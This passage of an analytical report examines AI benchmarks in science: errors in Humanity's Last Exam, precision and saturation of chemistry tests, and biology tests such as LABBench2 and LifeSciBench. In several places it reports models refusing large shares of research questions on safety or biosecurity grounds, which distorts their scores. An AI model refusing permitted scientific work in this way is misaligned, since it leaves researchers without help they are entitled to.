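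The corrections also change what the exam shows about overconfidence. Models state their confidence in each answer, and the calibration error measures how far that confidence is from their accuracy, with zero as the ideal. At release, GPT-4o's calibration error was 89% and o1's was 83%, which the organisers took as a sign that models are confident even on questions they can't answer. On the repaired questions, GPT-5.2's calibration error fell from 63% to 28% when it was graded against the corrected version, because many of its confident answers had been right. Across the whole exam the error fell only from 45% to 36%, so most of the overconfidence was real.

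### Official corrections and newer versions

The organisers had started correcting the exam before any outside audit appeared. After the release they ran a "bug bounty", in which anyone could report errors, and checked each report by hand. They also looked for questions that models answered correctly only with a search tool, and removed those whose answers were easy to find online. They replaced some of the removed questions with others from a backup pool.

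The bounty closed on March 21, 2025, and on April 3 the organisers finalised the public set at 2,500 questions, according to Scale AI's *Humanity's Last Exam*. That page gives the earlier size as 2,700, while an early abstract from Scale AI gives 3,000. Scores barely changed after the clean-up. FutureHouse published its audit three months later, so the bounty had probably missed many of the errors in chemistry and biology. This is unsurprising, because few people can check any one of these questions and fewer still would happen to look at it.

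In their 2026 paper, the organisers also announced HLE-Rolling, a version they would update regularly with corrections and new questions. They intended it to replace the original once models reach the highest score that the original's errors allow. Wikipedia's article *Humanity's Last Exam* reports that it has since launched. Unlike a static benchmark, HLE-Rolling can incorporate corrections, but two scores on it are comparable only if both testers used the same edition.

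The private questions have been less useful to outsiders so far because, as of August 2025, Scale AI did not report any scores on them. The organisers have since gained a second private set from thousands of late submissions and plan to use it in future evaluations.

A smaller version, HLE-Diamond, has started to replace the original. It comes from the same two organisations and contains 1,000 questions, half testing reasoning and half testing knowledge. In October 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) replaced the full exam with HLE-Diamond in its overall index of model ability. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* now lists the original as a legacy test, next to GPQA Diamond. The two became legacy tests for different reasons, since the best models had not yet saturated Humanity's Last Exam when HLE-Diamond replaced it.

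### Scores with and without tools

At release, GPT-4o scored 2.7%, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 4.1%, Gemini 1.5 Pro 4.6% and o1 8.0%. The difficulty filter had used all four models, so low scores were guaranteed. The scores were above zero mainly because a model can answer the same question differently on different attempts. The organisers warn that small gains near zero are weak evidence of progress. DeepSeek R1 was not used in the filter, so its score is a better guide to how hard the questions were. It scored 8.5% on the text-only questions, about the same as o1, which suggests that the exam was hard for that whole generation of models, not just for those used to select the questions.

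Scores then rose quickly. GPT-5 reached 25.3% by August 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of ±1.7 points, and the best models in the Alibaba team's tests a few months later were near 40%. Because the exam has 2,500 questions, its confidence intervals are less than a third as wide as GPQA Diamond's at the same score. Scale AI ranks one model above another only if their intervals do not overlap, so three models with scores from 19.2% to 21.6% shared second place in August 2025.

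The organisers also found that accuracy rose with reply length up to about 16,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), then fell. They conclude that a larger reasoning budget is not always better. But models probably write most on the questions that are hardest for them, so the fall does not show that extra reasoning lowers accuracy.

Published scores for 2026 need careful reading because only some testers let the model search the web and run code. Zoom's *Humanity's Last Exam Leaderboard for Agents with Tools* criticises many rankings for leaving out tool use and for mixing scores on the full exam with scores on the text-only part. ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude all gave wrong answers when Zoom's team asked them for the current best score.

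Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview scored 56.8% without tools and 64.7% with them, according to a digest of its test results titled *Humanity's Last Exam*. Anthropic blocked websites known to discuss the exam and counted an answer as wrong if the model had found it on one of them. Scores with and without tools measure different things, since a model with tools can look up an obscure fact instead of having to know it.

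The highest score with tools is 70.0%, for Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026. LLM Reference's *HLE With Tools* traces it to a table published by Moonshot. The same model scored 37% on HLE-Diamond in tests by Artificial Analysis. The two results come from different question sets and testers, and probably different tools, so the gap cannot be attributed to any one of these. A score on "Humanity's Last Exam" means little unless the version and the rules are also given.

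On the original exam, Artificial Analysis' *Humanity's Last Exam* lists Claude Fable 5 at 55.5% and Claude Opus 5 at 54.9%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Fable 5's score includes answers from the older Claude Opus 4.8, which replaced it on scientific questions it declined for safety reasons. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that Fable 5 refused 9% of the exam's questions and still scored 53%.

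The highest attainable score on the original test is well below 100%. If 15.4% of the answer keys are wrong and models never match them, the limit is about 85%. If 26% of the questions are flawed and a model still matches the key on a fifth of those, as Claude Opus 4.6 did, the limit is about 79%. Kimi K3.1 Pro's 70% may therefore be closer to the limit than it looks. Even a score at the limit would only show expert-level ability on short questions with known answers. The organisers say it would not by itself demonstrate an ability to do independent research.

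On HLE-Diamond, Claude Opus 5.5 led in October 2026 with 68%, ahead of GPT-6 Astra with 64% and Claude Fable 5.1 with 60%. Opus 5.5 and Astra both scored 78% on the reasoning questions, so the difference between them comes entirely from the knowledge questions, where Opus 5.5 scored 58% and Astra 50%. With 500 questions in that half, the 8-point gap is about two and a half standard errors, so it is unlikely to be chance. For a scientist choosing between the two models, the knowledge score is more useful than the total, though it still combines many fields.

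## Chemistry: ChemBench and the tests written after it

ChemBench, first released in 2024, is a specialised benchmark with more than 2,600 questions, about 15 times the number of chemistry questions in Humanity's Last Exam. Kevin Jablonka's research group at the University of Jena in Germany led the work. Other teams have since criticised ChemBench or wanted something it lacks. Most of them wrote a new test, so chemistry now has many benchmarks, and few of the scores can be compared across years.

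### What ChemBench contains

In *Behind the ChemBench Paper*, a post on a Springer Nature website, Jablonka describes how the project began. He was helping to train a language model for chemistry and could not find a suitable test for it. He had just started his own group, and everyone in it collected and reviewed questions daily. Alampara, Schilling-Wilhelmi and Jablonka (2025) report in *Lessons from the trenches on evaluating machine learning systems in materials science* that some of the questions came from university exams. The group also had to write software that could read answers in scientific notation or Roman numerals.

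Many questions give molecules as SMILES strings, which describe their structure in a line of characters. Ethanol, for instance, is written CCO, which stands for two carbon atoms and an oxygen atom in a chain, with the hydrogen atoms left out.

*Assessing the Chemical Intelligence of Large Language Models* (Runcie, Deane and Imrie, 2025) gives the most detailed count, listing 2,634 questions in eight subfields, 93% of them multiple choice. The last column of the table gives the standard error for a model that scores 50%.

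| Subfield | Questions | Standard error (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Medicinal chemistry preferences | 1,000 | 1.6 |
| Toxicity and safety | 675 | 1.9 |
| Organic chemistry | 429 | 2.4 |
| Physical chemistry | 165 | 3.9 |
| General chemistry | 149 | 4.1 |
| Inorganic chemistry | 92 | 5.2 |
| Materials science | 84 | 5.5 |
| Technical chemistry | 40 | 7.9 |
| All | 2,634 | 1.0 |

The peer-reviewed version has 2,788 questions, according to *Large Language Models Transform Organic Synthesis From Reaction Prediction to Automation* (2025), a review article. *AgentSPEX* (2026), a paper on programming AI agents, gives the same total and a count of nine domains. Jablonka's group may have added a domain before publication, or the Oxford count may be one too low.

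### What the extra questions buy

Humanity's Last Exam has about 175 chemistry questions, so a score of 50% on them has a standard error of 3.8 points. If those questions were spread evenly over six subfields, each subfield would have about 29 questions and a standard error of about 9 points. One model would then have to lead another by about 26 points in a subfield for chance to be an unlikely explanation, whereas a lead of 7 points is enough in ChemBench's organic chemistry section.

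The comparison is even less favourable to Humanity's Last Exam for the many models that read only text. Runcie and colleagues count 165 chemistry questions in it, 65 of which include an image. A text-only model can attempt the other 100, and the standard error of its score is 5 points.

Of the 214 chemistry questions in GPQA's main set, 208 are on organic or general chemistry, three on inorganic, two on analytical and one on physical chemistry. ChemBench has 165 questions on physical chemistry.

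ChemBench's coverage is uneven. Its technical chemistry score rests on 40 questions and is hardly more precise than a score on one-sixth of the chemistry questions in Humanity's Last Exam would be. Preferences and toxicity together make up 64% of the questions, so they dominate the overall score. Giving the eight subfields equal weight would correct this, but the 40 technical questions would then count as much as the 1,000 on preferences, and the standard error of the average would rise from 1.0 to 1.6 points. Alampara and colleagues show that the ranking of models on ChemBench's multiple-choice questions changes with the scoring rule and with how the scores are combined.

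Testers also lose precision if they use only part of the collection. *AgentSPEX* sampled ten questions from each domain, 90 in all. At a score of 50%, the standard error is about 5 percentage points overall and 16 for a single domain.

### The comparison with chemists

Jablonka's group wanted to know whether a score of 50%, for example, was good, so they asked colleagues to take the test. Few chemists read SMILES easily, so the group built a website that drew the molecules for them. Chemistry World's *Large language models are better than humans at answering chemistry questions*, which covered the first version of the paper, reported that the leading models beat the chemists in every topic area. The models were poor at judging whether their own answers were right and could not apply chemical reasoning reliably.

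The result reflects breadth of knowledge more than expertise. A chemist usually knows one or two subfields well, so a test that runs from toxicology to materials science favours a model that has read about all of them. A fairer test of expertise would compare the models with specialists in each subfield, such as toxicologists on toxicology questions.

High scores also don't show that a model can plan laboratory work. According to the review article on organic synthesis, ChemBench can't replace direct tests of whether a model predicts the right products, yields or synthetic routes, and leading models with strong overall scores still failed on some basic tasks.

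### ChemIQ: questions written by a program

Runcie and colleagues criticise ChemBench mainly because models can often answer its multiple-choice questions by eliminating options instead of working out the answer, and because it barely separates models that perform very differently on other tests. For example, OpenAI's reasoning model o1 scored 64%, while GPT-4o, which does not reason at length before answering, scored 61%.

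The 3-point gap between the two models is probably real, since the standard error of the difference is about 1.3 points, but it is much smaller than the 23-point gap Vals AI measured between them on GPQA Diamond. GPQA Diamond is also multiple choice, so the format alone can't explain why the ChemBench gap is so small. The preference questions may explain part of it. If both models got half of those right, the gap on the remaining questions would be about 5 points. Many of those remaining questions probably test recall, which long reasoning does little to improve.

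The Oxford team's remedy was ChemIQ, a set of 816 short-answer questions about organic molecules, released in May 2025. A program generates the questions and works out most of the answers from the molecules' structures. In one task, it marks two random positions on a molecule, and the model has to count the bonds on the shortest path between them. In another, the model gets two SMILES strings for the same molecule and has to match the atoms. For example, CCO and OCC both describe ethanol, so the first atom in one string is the third in the other. The program uses only molecules without symmetry for this task, because a symmetrical molecule would have several correct matchings.

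In other tasks, the model must give a molecule's systematic name, the product of a reaction, or the structure that fits a nuclear magnetic resonance (NMR) spectrum, a measurement from which chemists infer how atoms are connected. ChemIQ accepts any name that a standard program can convert back into the right structure, whereas earlier tests compared names with a single official version.

Reasoning models scored 50–57% at their highest settings, and the others scored 3–7%. The table compares two OpenAI models on four of the tasks.

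| Task | GPT-4o (%) | o3-mini, highest reasoning setting (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Shortest path, standard SMILES | 11 | 89 |
| Matching atoms, shuffled SMILES | 0 | 52 |
| Systematic names of drug-like molecules | 0 | 29 |
| Reaction products | 18 | 56 |

ChemIQ clearly separates reasoning models from other models, but part of the difference has little to do with chemistry. GPT-4o counted the carbon atoms in a molecule correctly only 4% of the time, and a model that can't count characters in a string will fail most of the other tasks too. Even the reasoning models seem to have relied partly on shortcuts. o3-mini's accuracy on the shortest-path task fell by about 40% when it was given shuffled SMILES strings for the same molecules. Answer format also affected scores. DeepSeek R1's score rose from 24% to 50% when the team used a more tolerant program to find its answers.

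A chemist would leave many of these tasks to software, which does them perfectly. Bartmann, Schimunek and colleagues (2026) argue in *MolecularIQ* that the tasks are still worth testing, because a model that can't identify the rings and functional groups in a molecule has no basis for reasoning about how the molecule will react. This justifies treating a low score as a warning, though a high score only shows that the model can read the notation.

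Because a program generates the questions, the team can easily replace them or make them harder. Two months after the first version, a revision increased the number of questions from 796 to 816 and improved those on NMR. OpenAI's GPT-5 then set a new record, according to *GPT-5 achieves state-of-the-art chemical intelligence*, a post on the Oxford group's blog, Blopig. By January 2026, Bartmann and colleagues considered many of the tasks saturated.

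They responded with a new benchmark, MolecularIQ, instead of a harder edition of ChemIQ. It has 5,111 questions, and software can check every answer exactly. Most counting questions are paired with a second question that asks which atoms the model counted, to catch lucky guesses. MolecularIQ has a fixed version for comparing models and a generator that can produce new questions when models saturate the fixed set. The questions cover only 849 molecules, about six per molecule, so the true standard error is probably larger than the usual formula gives.

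### ChemPro: school chemistry in four levels

Baranwal and Vyas (2026) built *ChemPro* because most chemistry benchmarks start at university level and rely on a few annotators to judge difficulty. Its roughly 4,100 questions come from Indian school materials and online quizzes, and the source determines each question's level. They cover organic, inorganic, physical and biological chemistry, and some require a numerical answer.

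| Level | Source | Questions | o1 (%) | GPT-4o (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | Online quizzes | 795 | 97 | 95 |
| Medium | Textbooks for grades 9–10 | 335 | 99 | 98 |
| Challenging | Textbooks for grades 11–12 | 665 | 85 | 84 |
| Difficult | Engineering entrance exam, 2020–2024 | 2,315 | 76 | 71 |

The scores cover only the multiple-choice questions. Each question had a source check, an expert review and automated checks, and the team replaced diagrams with text.

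Accuracy fell by an average of 13 points between the two hardest levels, although the entrance exam follows the same syllabus as the textbooks. Baranwal and Vyas conclude that models struggle with combining several steps, not with the underlying concepts. That is plausible, but models may also have seen the textbook questions more often in training. The team's test for leaks found that about 8% of the questions may have been exposed. The team argues that the exam questions resist memorisation because they need several steps, but needing several steps offers little protection if a worked solution is online.

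The newest OpenAI models in the ChemPro study are o1 and o3-mini, which were more than a year old when it appeared in February 2026. Current models would almost certainly do much better. In *ScienceArena* (2026), a study of recent science olympiads, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro averaged 86.3% on the chemistry papers, which are considerably harder than an entrance exam. ChemPro is probably close to saturation for the best models, but it can still help to compare small ones, since models with about 7 billion parameters scored 53–58% on its hardest level.

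### ChemInsight: linked questions for advanced chemistry

Hu, Zou and colleagues objected in *ChemInsight* (November 2026) that existing tests reduce a model's performance to one number and don't show where it fails. This objection is not quite fair to ChemBench, whose software reports results by topic. The paper also confuses ChemBench with ChemLLMBench, an earlier test with eight tasks.

ChemInsight has 203 questions, mainly on organic chemistry, in 50 bundles of related questions that get progressively harder. The experts who wrote the questions and checked one another's work were chemistry majors at leading universities. The answers must not be findable through search engines or the main chemistry databases, and no question is multiple choice. Software checks molecular structures against the answer key, and a language model grades written explanations.

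A model gets two scores. The scope score is the share of all available points that it earns. The depth score rewards it for completing whole bundles and uses the 23 bundles in which the questions build on one another:

depth points for a bundle = 2 × points earned × sin³(πω/2)

where ω is the share of the bundle the model has completed. In a bundle worth 6 points, a model that earns all 6 gets 12 depth points. One that earns 3 gets 2 × 3 × 0.354, or about 2.1, so half the work brings less than a fifth of the credit. The paper then divides by 524, twice the total for all 50 bundles. If only the 23 linked bundles can earn depth points, even a perfect model would score below 100%.

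Gemini 3 Pro did best of the models, with 27.8% for scope and 10.7% for depth. GPT-5 scored 21.5% and 6.9%. Human experts scored 36.3% for scope. Hu and colleagues argue that the depth score adds information, because Gemini 2.5 Pro nearly matched GPT-5 on scope but was one percentage point lower on depth. With only 23 bundles, a difference that small could easily be due to chance.

Hu and colleagues also gave the models 50 simpler questions to find out why the models failed. The models predicted the properties of compounds well, with the reasoning models reaching about 90%, but they gave the correct SMILES string for a named compound only 29–57% of the time. The researchers conclude that SMILES is the main bottleneck, and report that performance on questions with SMILES answers accounts for 82% of the variation in total scores. That figure is partly a result of the scoring, since about two-thirds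 of the points involve generating a structure, so the simpler questions are better evidence for the conclusion.

The low human score leaves some doubt about the answer key. Experts lost almost two-thirds of the points, and the paper does not report how many people took the test or whether anyone examined their disagreements with the key. One of the paper's two sample bundles contains an error. It asks how a reaction changes when the starting molecule has a four-membered ring instead of a three-membered one, but gives the molecule with the three-membered ring both times. The product in the answer key has one more carbon atom than the printed ingredients can supply. The error may be only in the paper, but a model working from the printed question could not reach the keyed answer.

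### New tests in place of updates

Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) released *ChemEval* before ChemIQ, ChemPro and ChemInsight appeared. They set 42 tasks because they thought existing tests missed what working chemists need. *QCBench* (2025) covers quantitative problems and takes some of its questions from older benchmarks. Three more benchmarks appeared in or just before the second half of 2026. *SupraBench* (2026) covers supramolecular chemistry, which studies how separate molecules bind to one another. *ChemArgus* (2026) locates the step at which an answer went wrong. *ChemDeduce* (2026) has models identify unknown chemicals through simulated experiments.

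Many of these tests were written for good reasons. Adding multiple-choice questions to ChemBench wouldn't turn it into a simulated laboratory, and a subfield it hardly covers needs its own questions. But the results of the different tests don't form a record of progress.

| Test | Released | Best score in its paper or an early report | Model |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChemBench | 2024 | 64% | o1 |
| ChemIQ | May 2025 | 57% | A reasoning model from early 2025 |
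| ChemPro, hardest level | February 2026 | 76% | o1 |
| ChemInsight | November 2026 | 28% | Gemini 3 Pro |

The apparent decline in chemistry scores since 2024 doesn't show that models have become worse, because the tests differ in difficulty and too few models were run on more than one of them to correct for this. GPT-4o scored 61%, at most 7%, and 71% on the first three tests but was not run on ChemInsight. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored over 50% on ChemIQ and 21% on ChemInsight. Tracing progress since 2024 would require running current models on ChemBench or old models on the new tests, and developers have withdrawn some of the old models.

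Refusals by newer models also complicate scoring, especially in chemistry. In *onepot-Bench 0* (2026), a set of three practical chemistry tests, Claude Fable 5 refused a noticeable share of questions on one test, and refused more at higher reasoning settings. If testers count refusals as wrong answers, a cautious model may look less knowledgeable than an older one. ChemBench's software detects refusals and reports them separately.

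### Has ChemBench itself changed?

Jablonka's group, LamaLab, designed ChemBench so that others could extend it. The documentation, *Welcome to ChemBench*, describes an open-source package to which anyone can add questions, models or scoring methods. The group has since extended ChemBench with a second set of questions, MaCBench, for models that interpret images.

The software has changed more than the original questions. Ecosyste.ms' *chembench*, a record of activity on the project, shows 192 proposed code changes by about September 2025, of which the team had accepted 95. An automated coding tool had submitted 76 of the 192. There were 58 unresolved issues, very few of them labelled as being about the questions. The record doesn't cover later work, but in May 2026 PyPI's *recent updates for chembench* (2025) still listed only one packaged release, from February 2025. The *AgentSPEX* paper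 of April 2026 reports 2,788 questions, the same number as the peer-reviewed version.

Alampara and colleagues, two of whom worked on ChemBench with Jablonka, explain why this is common. Funders often pay for new benchmarks but less often for maintenance, so researchers have more reason to start a test than to repair one. The group wants developers to number their versions, secure long-term funding, and state at the outset what score would count as solving the test and what should replace it.

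They also acknowledge a weakness that updates alone would not fix. They collected ChemBench's first questions from whatever sources they had, so it is hard to say which skills the total score measures. For MaCBench, they started with specific hypotheses about what models can't do and wrote tasks to test those hypotheses.

The maintainers of an open collection could keep the 2024 questions as a fixed, numbered set and report scores on new ones separately. Readers could then compare models from different years on the same questions, and chemists could still add questions to topics that have few, starting with technical chemistry, which has only 40.

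## Biology: withheld questions, expert rubrics and monthly renewal

Several newer biology tests give the model a piece of a researcher's daily work, such as reading a figure or finding a record in a database, whereas most chemistry tests pose self-contained problems about molecules and reactions. Developers have also tried different ways to keep these biology tests useful after release. FutureHouse withheld a fifth of LAB-Bench from publication, OpenAI had experts write detailed marking schemes for LifeSciBench, and a university team designed DBench-Bio so that models write new questions every month.

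### LAB-Bench and its withheld fifth

FutureHouse, which later audited the chemistry and biology answers in Humanity's Last Exam, released LAB-Bench in July 2024. *LAB-Bench* (Rodriques, 2024) describes 2,457 multiple-choice questions in eight categories. Three involve finding information in research papers, their supplementary files or databases. Others involve interpreting figures, interpreting tables, working with DNA and protein sequences, and reasoning about lab protocols. The last category has 41 scenarios about molecular cloning, in which a biologist inserts a piece of DNA into a carrier so that cells will copy it. Rodriques expected each scenario to take a trained molecular biologist at least ten minutes.

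FutureHouse also gave the questions to human testers, who did much better than almost every model in every category. The one exception was Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which narrowly beat them on tables when FutureHouse counted only the questions each had chosen to answer. But the humans could use any tool except AI chatbots, while the models had no tools, so the comparison is fair only for figures, tables and protocols, where tools aren't necessary. Rodriques warns that the human score for cloning may be unreasonably low for trained molecular biologists, because many testers decided that the scenarios were not worth their time.

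FutureHouse published 80% of the questions and withheld the other 20% so that it could check for contamination by comparing a model's scores on the two sets. With about 1,970 public and 490 private questions, a model that scores around 60% would need a gap of more than about 5 points for chance to be an unlikely explanation. The comparison can therefore detect widespread memorisation across the whole test, but it is too imprecise to be useful for the 41 cloning scenarios, where only about eight are private and the gap would have to be nearly 40 points.

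Within two years, models had passed the human score on the cloning scenarios and come close to the maximum in some other categories. Rodriques had written that a system with high accuracy on the cloning scenarios would probably be useful to molecular biologists. The test's makers now think those questions were too narrow, because in each one the model only had to choose an option about one aspect of an experiment, not design the whole experiment.

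### LABBench2: more realistic tasks, all of them public

The successor to LAB-Bench comes from Edison Scientific, a company where several of the original makers now work. Laurent (2026), in *LABBench2*, announced it in February 2026 with 1,892 tasks, while Laurent, Bou and colleagues (2026) count 1,912 in the accompanying paper. They dropped multiple choice and made models find more of the material themselves. The original test supplied the figure it asked about, but the new one asks about each figure in three ways: with the image supplied, with the whole paper supplied, or with neither, so that the model must first find the paper. Comparing the three scores shows whether a model fails at searching or at reading.

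The team also added questions about patents and clinical trials, and a category about judging evidence. That category uses studies that experts had excluded from systematic reviews, which survey all the research on one medical question. The model has to explain why the experts excluded each study.

The table gives the number of tasks and the best score on Edison Scientific's *LABBench2* leaderboard.

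| Category | Tasks | Best score (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Clinical trials | 120 | 93 |
| Patents | 121 | 91 |
| Judging evidence | 150 | 90 |
| Research papers | 168 | 85 |
| Tables: image / paper / search | 100 each | 95 / 88 / 70 |
| Figures: image / paper / search | 101 each | 66 / 64 / 43 |
| Lab protocols | 125 | 62 |
| Databases | 86 | 45 |
| Sequences | 400 | 44 |
| Supplementary files | 125 | 37 |
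| Cloning | 14 | 36 |

Laurent and colleagues report that accuracy was 26% to 46% lower than on the matching parts of LAB-Bench, depending on the model. In the three new categories, however, the best scores were 90% or more from the start, which leaves little room for improvement. Most of the remaining difficulty is in databases, supplementary files, sequences and cloning. For figures, the best score hardly changes when the model gets the whole paper instead of the image, but it falls by more than 20 points when the model has to find the paper.

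Cloning now has only 14 tasks, each much more demanding than before because the model must design the complete experiment, including the DNA and enzymes. One task is therefore worth about 7 percentage points, and a score of 36% has a standard error of about 13 points. Cloning still counts as much in the leaderboard's overall average as the 400 sequence tasks. Figures and tables make up six of the 15 scores in that average, because each has three versions that count separately.

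The highest average on the LABBench2 leaderboard is 60.9%, for OpenAI's GPT-5.2 with web search and code execution. Without these tools, the same model averages 34.5%. A score therefore measures a model and its tools together, and the lower figure is more relevant to a biologist who plans to use a model without web access.

#### How the team checks answers that have no single key

Many biological tasks have more than one correct answer. To copy a stretch of DNA with the polymerase chain reaction (PCR), for example, a biologist needs two short pieces of DNA called primers, and many pairs would work. LABBench2's software simulates the reaction with the primers the model proposes and checks the result. It checks cloning plans in a similar way. A biologist on the team wrote templates for 20 types of sequence task, and the team turned each into 20 questions by changing the sequence or the data.

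For the protocol questions, experts took a working procedure and introduced an error that would clearly ruin the experiment, such as a wrong incubation temperature. The model reads a description of the failed result and has to identify a cause. Some of the protocols came from the experts' own unpublished work, which makes it harder for a model to find the original and compare it with the altered version.

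#### What the team gave up

LABBench2 has no private questions and no human baseline, according to its paper. Anyone can download the tasks, which makes independent checks easy. Inspect Evals' *LABBench2*, an entry in a test catalogue on a UK government site, reports a June 2026 run of GPT-5.2 on six parts of the benchmark, with all six results within one standard error of the paper's figures. But if a future model scores much higher, outsiders will have no private questions for testing whether it had seen the answers.

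Refusals distorted the biology scores in the same run. GPT-5.2 declined about 40% of the cloning tasks on biosecurity grounds and scored 28.6%, or four out of 14. If it refused six, it solved half of the eight it attempted. The model that graded the written answers also refused sometimes, which left nine of the 168 questions about research papers without a score.

According to its *Benchmarks* page, Edison Scientific last updated the LABBench2 results in March 2026, while BixBench3, its newer test of computational biology, has results from October. The LABBench2 leaderboard therefore leaves out several generations of newer models, and current models would probably score higher than those listed.

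### LifeSciBench: free answers and expert rubrics

OpenAI released LifeSciBench in June 2026 with 750 tasks. In *LifeSciBench*, Liu, Ho and colleagues classify each task by workflow and field. The seven workflows are handling evidence, analysis, design, scientific reasoning, validation, translation (connecting lab results to patients) and communication. The seven fields range from genomics to clinical science. This gives 49 combinations with an average of 15 tasks each, too few to rank models on any one combination. The communication workflow has only nine tasks.

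The 173 writers all had doctorates and at least two years' experience in the biotechnology or pharmaceutical industry. They wrote each task as a request to a knowledgeable colleague, often with data files attached, along with a rubric for marking the answer. The rubrics contain 19,020 criteria, about 25 per task. A model passes a task if it earns at least 70% of the points.

One of the published tasks provides measurements of gene activity across a slice of a cervical tumour. The model has to sort the measured spots into four groups, name the main cell type in each, and recommend the one or two most promising targeted therapies. The rubric awards 10 points for identifying two of the groups as tumour, and 6 for suggesting the drug enfortumab vedotin while acknowledging that it is not yet an established standard of care for cervical cancer.

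This rubric also gives credit for five possible drug targets, although the prompt asks for only one or two therapies. The paper prints the detailed criteria for one target. If the other four have the same weights, the rubric adds up to 100 points. In that case, a model that did everything right but discussed only the two targets the rubric favours would get 73 points, just above the pass mark of 70. A less focused answer that listed all five could score higher. One example doesn't show how common this problem is, but reviewers were supposed to remove criteria that the question hadn't asked for.

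#### Review and agreement

Every task went through at least two rounds of expert review and an average of six automated review cycles. Reviewers checked that the rubric matched the question, that the task needed scientific judgement, and that the facts and wording were right. When a task had no directly verifiable answer, at least 90% of the experts consulted had to agree.

A separate group of 453 reviewers then rated the finished tasks. They agreed in 98.3% of cases that a task was realistic and in 96.5% that it had a sound scientific basis. These ratings are good evidence that the tasks resemble real work, but weaker evidence that the rubrics are correct, because the reviewers did not solve the tasks. The student check of Humanity's Last Exam, in which solvers worked through each question in full, was better suited to finding wrong answers.

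Liu and colleagues also had experts mark a sample of model answers and compared their marks with the automated ones. They name the agreement measures they used but don't report the results. This is a serious omission for a test with a pass mark, since a slightly lenient grader could turn many near misses into passes. On 109 tasks, GPT-Rosalind, the leading model, earned at least half the points on average but passed less than a fifth of the time.

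#### Scores, and who sells the winner

The score in the table is the average share of rubric points, and the pass rate is the share of tasks on which the model reached 70%.

| Model | Developer | Score (%) | Pass rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-Rosalind | OpenAI | 57.6 | 36.1 |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 51.9 | 25.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Google | 51.5 | 23.6 |
| GPT-5.4 | OpenAI | 47.9 | 20.7 |
| Grok 4.3 | xAI | 39.9 | 13.0 |

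GPT-Rosalind passed 45% of the text-only tasks but 28% of those with files or web links. OpenAI's *Introducing LifeSciBench* (2026) also reports that it passed only 15% of tasks with a numerical answer. Every model failed the same 171 tasks. Some of those may be very hard and others may have faulty rubrics. The paper doesn't include scores from human scientists, so it is difficult to tell which are which.

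GPT-Rosalind is a model for life-science research that OpenAI sells to approved organisations. OpenAI says in *Introducing new capabilities to GPT‑Rosalind* that it designed LifeSciBench to measure and improve the model. GPT-Rosalind's pass rate is 10 points higher than GPT-5.5's, a lead too large to be chance. But a developer that uses a test to guide its work will tend to improve most on what the test rewards, even if it never trains on the questions. The lead may therefore overstate how much better the model is at other biological work. Liu and colleagues disclose OpenAI's role and ask readers to take it into account. An outside team would have to run the models on fresh tasks to find out how much that role affects the results.

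Later results are also hard to compare. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* page gives 60.3% for that model and 59.9% for GPT-5.6 Sol, both general-purpose models. If these are average rubric scores on the same tasks, both have overtaken the specialised GPT-Rosalind. However, OpenAI calls this version of the benchmark "Gold v1" and doesn't specify the metric. It left out Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and 5.1 because they refuse most of the questions. The refusals matter to biologists, but the omission leaves the published ranking without two of OpenAI's strongest competitors.

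OpenAI's *GeneBench-Pro* tests multi-step statistical analysis in genomics and related fields (Li and Ho, 2026). OpenAI made 10 of the 129 problems public, gave 50 to an outside tester and kept the rest. The tester can check OpenAI's scores without putting the problems online. This addresses a weakness of LAB-Bench's private set, which only FutureHouse could use.

### DBench-Bio: new questions every month

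Writing and reviewing tasks by hand takes so long that models may have changed by the time a test is ready. In *Can Large Language Models Derive New Knowledge?*, Yang, Lin and colleagues (2026) propose automating the whole process. Their benchmark, DBench-Bio, tests whether a model can work out a newly published biological finding. They designed it for monthly updates and began with papers from December 2025 and January 2026.

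In the first stage, a program collects abstracts from journals in the top quarter of their field by impact factor, a measure of how often researchers cite a journal. The journals cover 12 fields, including cell biology, genetics and pharmacology. Yang and colleagues want only papers published after the release of the model under test, so that its training data doesn't include the findings.

In the second stage, a language model such as DeepSeek-V3.2 turns each abstract into one question and a short list of points that answer it. The question must be about the main finding, usually a cause or a mechanism, and the answer leaves out exact numbers.

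In the third stage, a model rates each question and answer from 1 to 5 for relevance to the field, clarity, and centrality, meaning how well the question captures the paper's main finding. A question passes only if it scores at least 4 for relevance and 5 for clarity and centrality. A model also grades the answers from 1 to 5 by comparing them with the key.

#### Quality checks and results

The team compared the model's ratings of 100 question–answer pairs with those of three human experts. It estimated that the model's rating had a 0.99 probability of being at least as good as a randomly chosen expert's for relevance and centrality, 0.89 for clarity and 0.86 for grading answers. Models therefore seem able to apply these criteria about as well as human experts.

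None of the criteria covers correctness. Only the model that rates centrality is given the abstract, and its instructions don't include checking the answer against it. A clear, central question with a garbled answer could therefore pass the ratings for relevance, clarity and centrality.

Many of the questions also have several reasonable answers. One question is how brusatol, a plant compound, inhibits gastric cancer. The answer key describes a mechanism that one research team had recently studied, which begins when brusatol binds to a metabolic enzyme called P4HA2. A model answered that brusatol suppresses the NRF2 pathway, which protects cells from oxidative stress and is the compound's best-known target. Yang and colleagues count this as an error, but a drug can act in more than one way, and nothing in the question indicated that it was about P4HA2.

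Scores were low for every model in both months, and GPT-5.2 did best. Literature search made little difference by itself but helped when combined with step-by-step planning. All the models were weakest in mathematical and computational biology. Many scored above 90% on the biology questions in MMLU-Pro, so they knew the textbook material well. Yang and colleagues conclude that models are good at recalling knowledge but poor at discovering it. But the brusatol example suggests that part of the gap exists because even an excellent biologist would often guess the wrong mechanism.

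#### Does recency rule out contamination?

Yang and colleagues call the benchmark contamination-free because its papers are newer than the models. By that standard, the first set isn't quite contamination-free. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 on December 11, 2025, and three other models in the study also came out that month, so some of the December papers may be older than the models. The overlap probably had little effect, because developers usually stop collecting training data well before they release a model.

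Preprints are a bigger problem, because biologists often post a paper on a public server such as bioRxiv months before a journal publishes it. A paper with a journal date of December 2025 may have been online since the spring, in time for a developer to include it in a model's training data. Conference abstracts and doctoral theses can reveal a result even earlier. The team describes no search for earlier versions. It did restrict the literature search tool to papers from before the test month, but a preprint of the same paper could easily date from before then.

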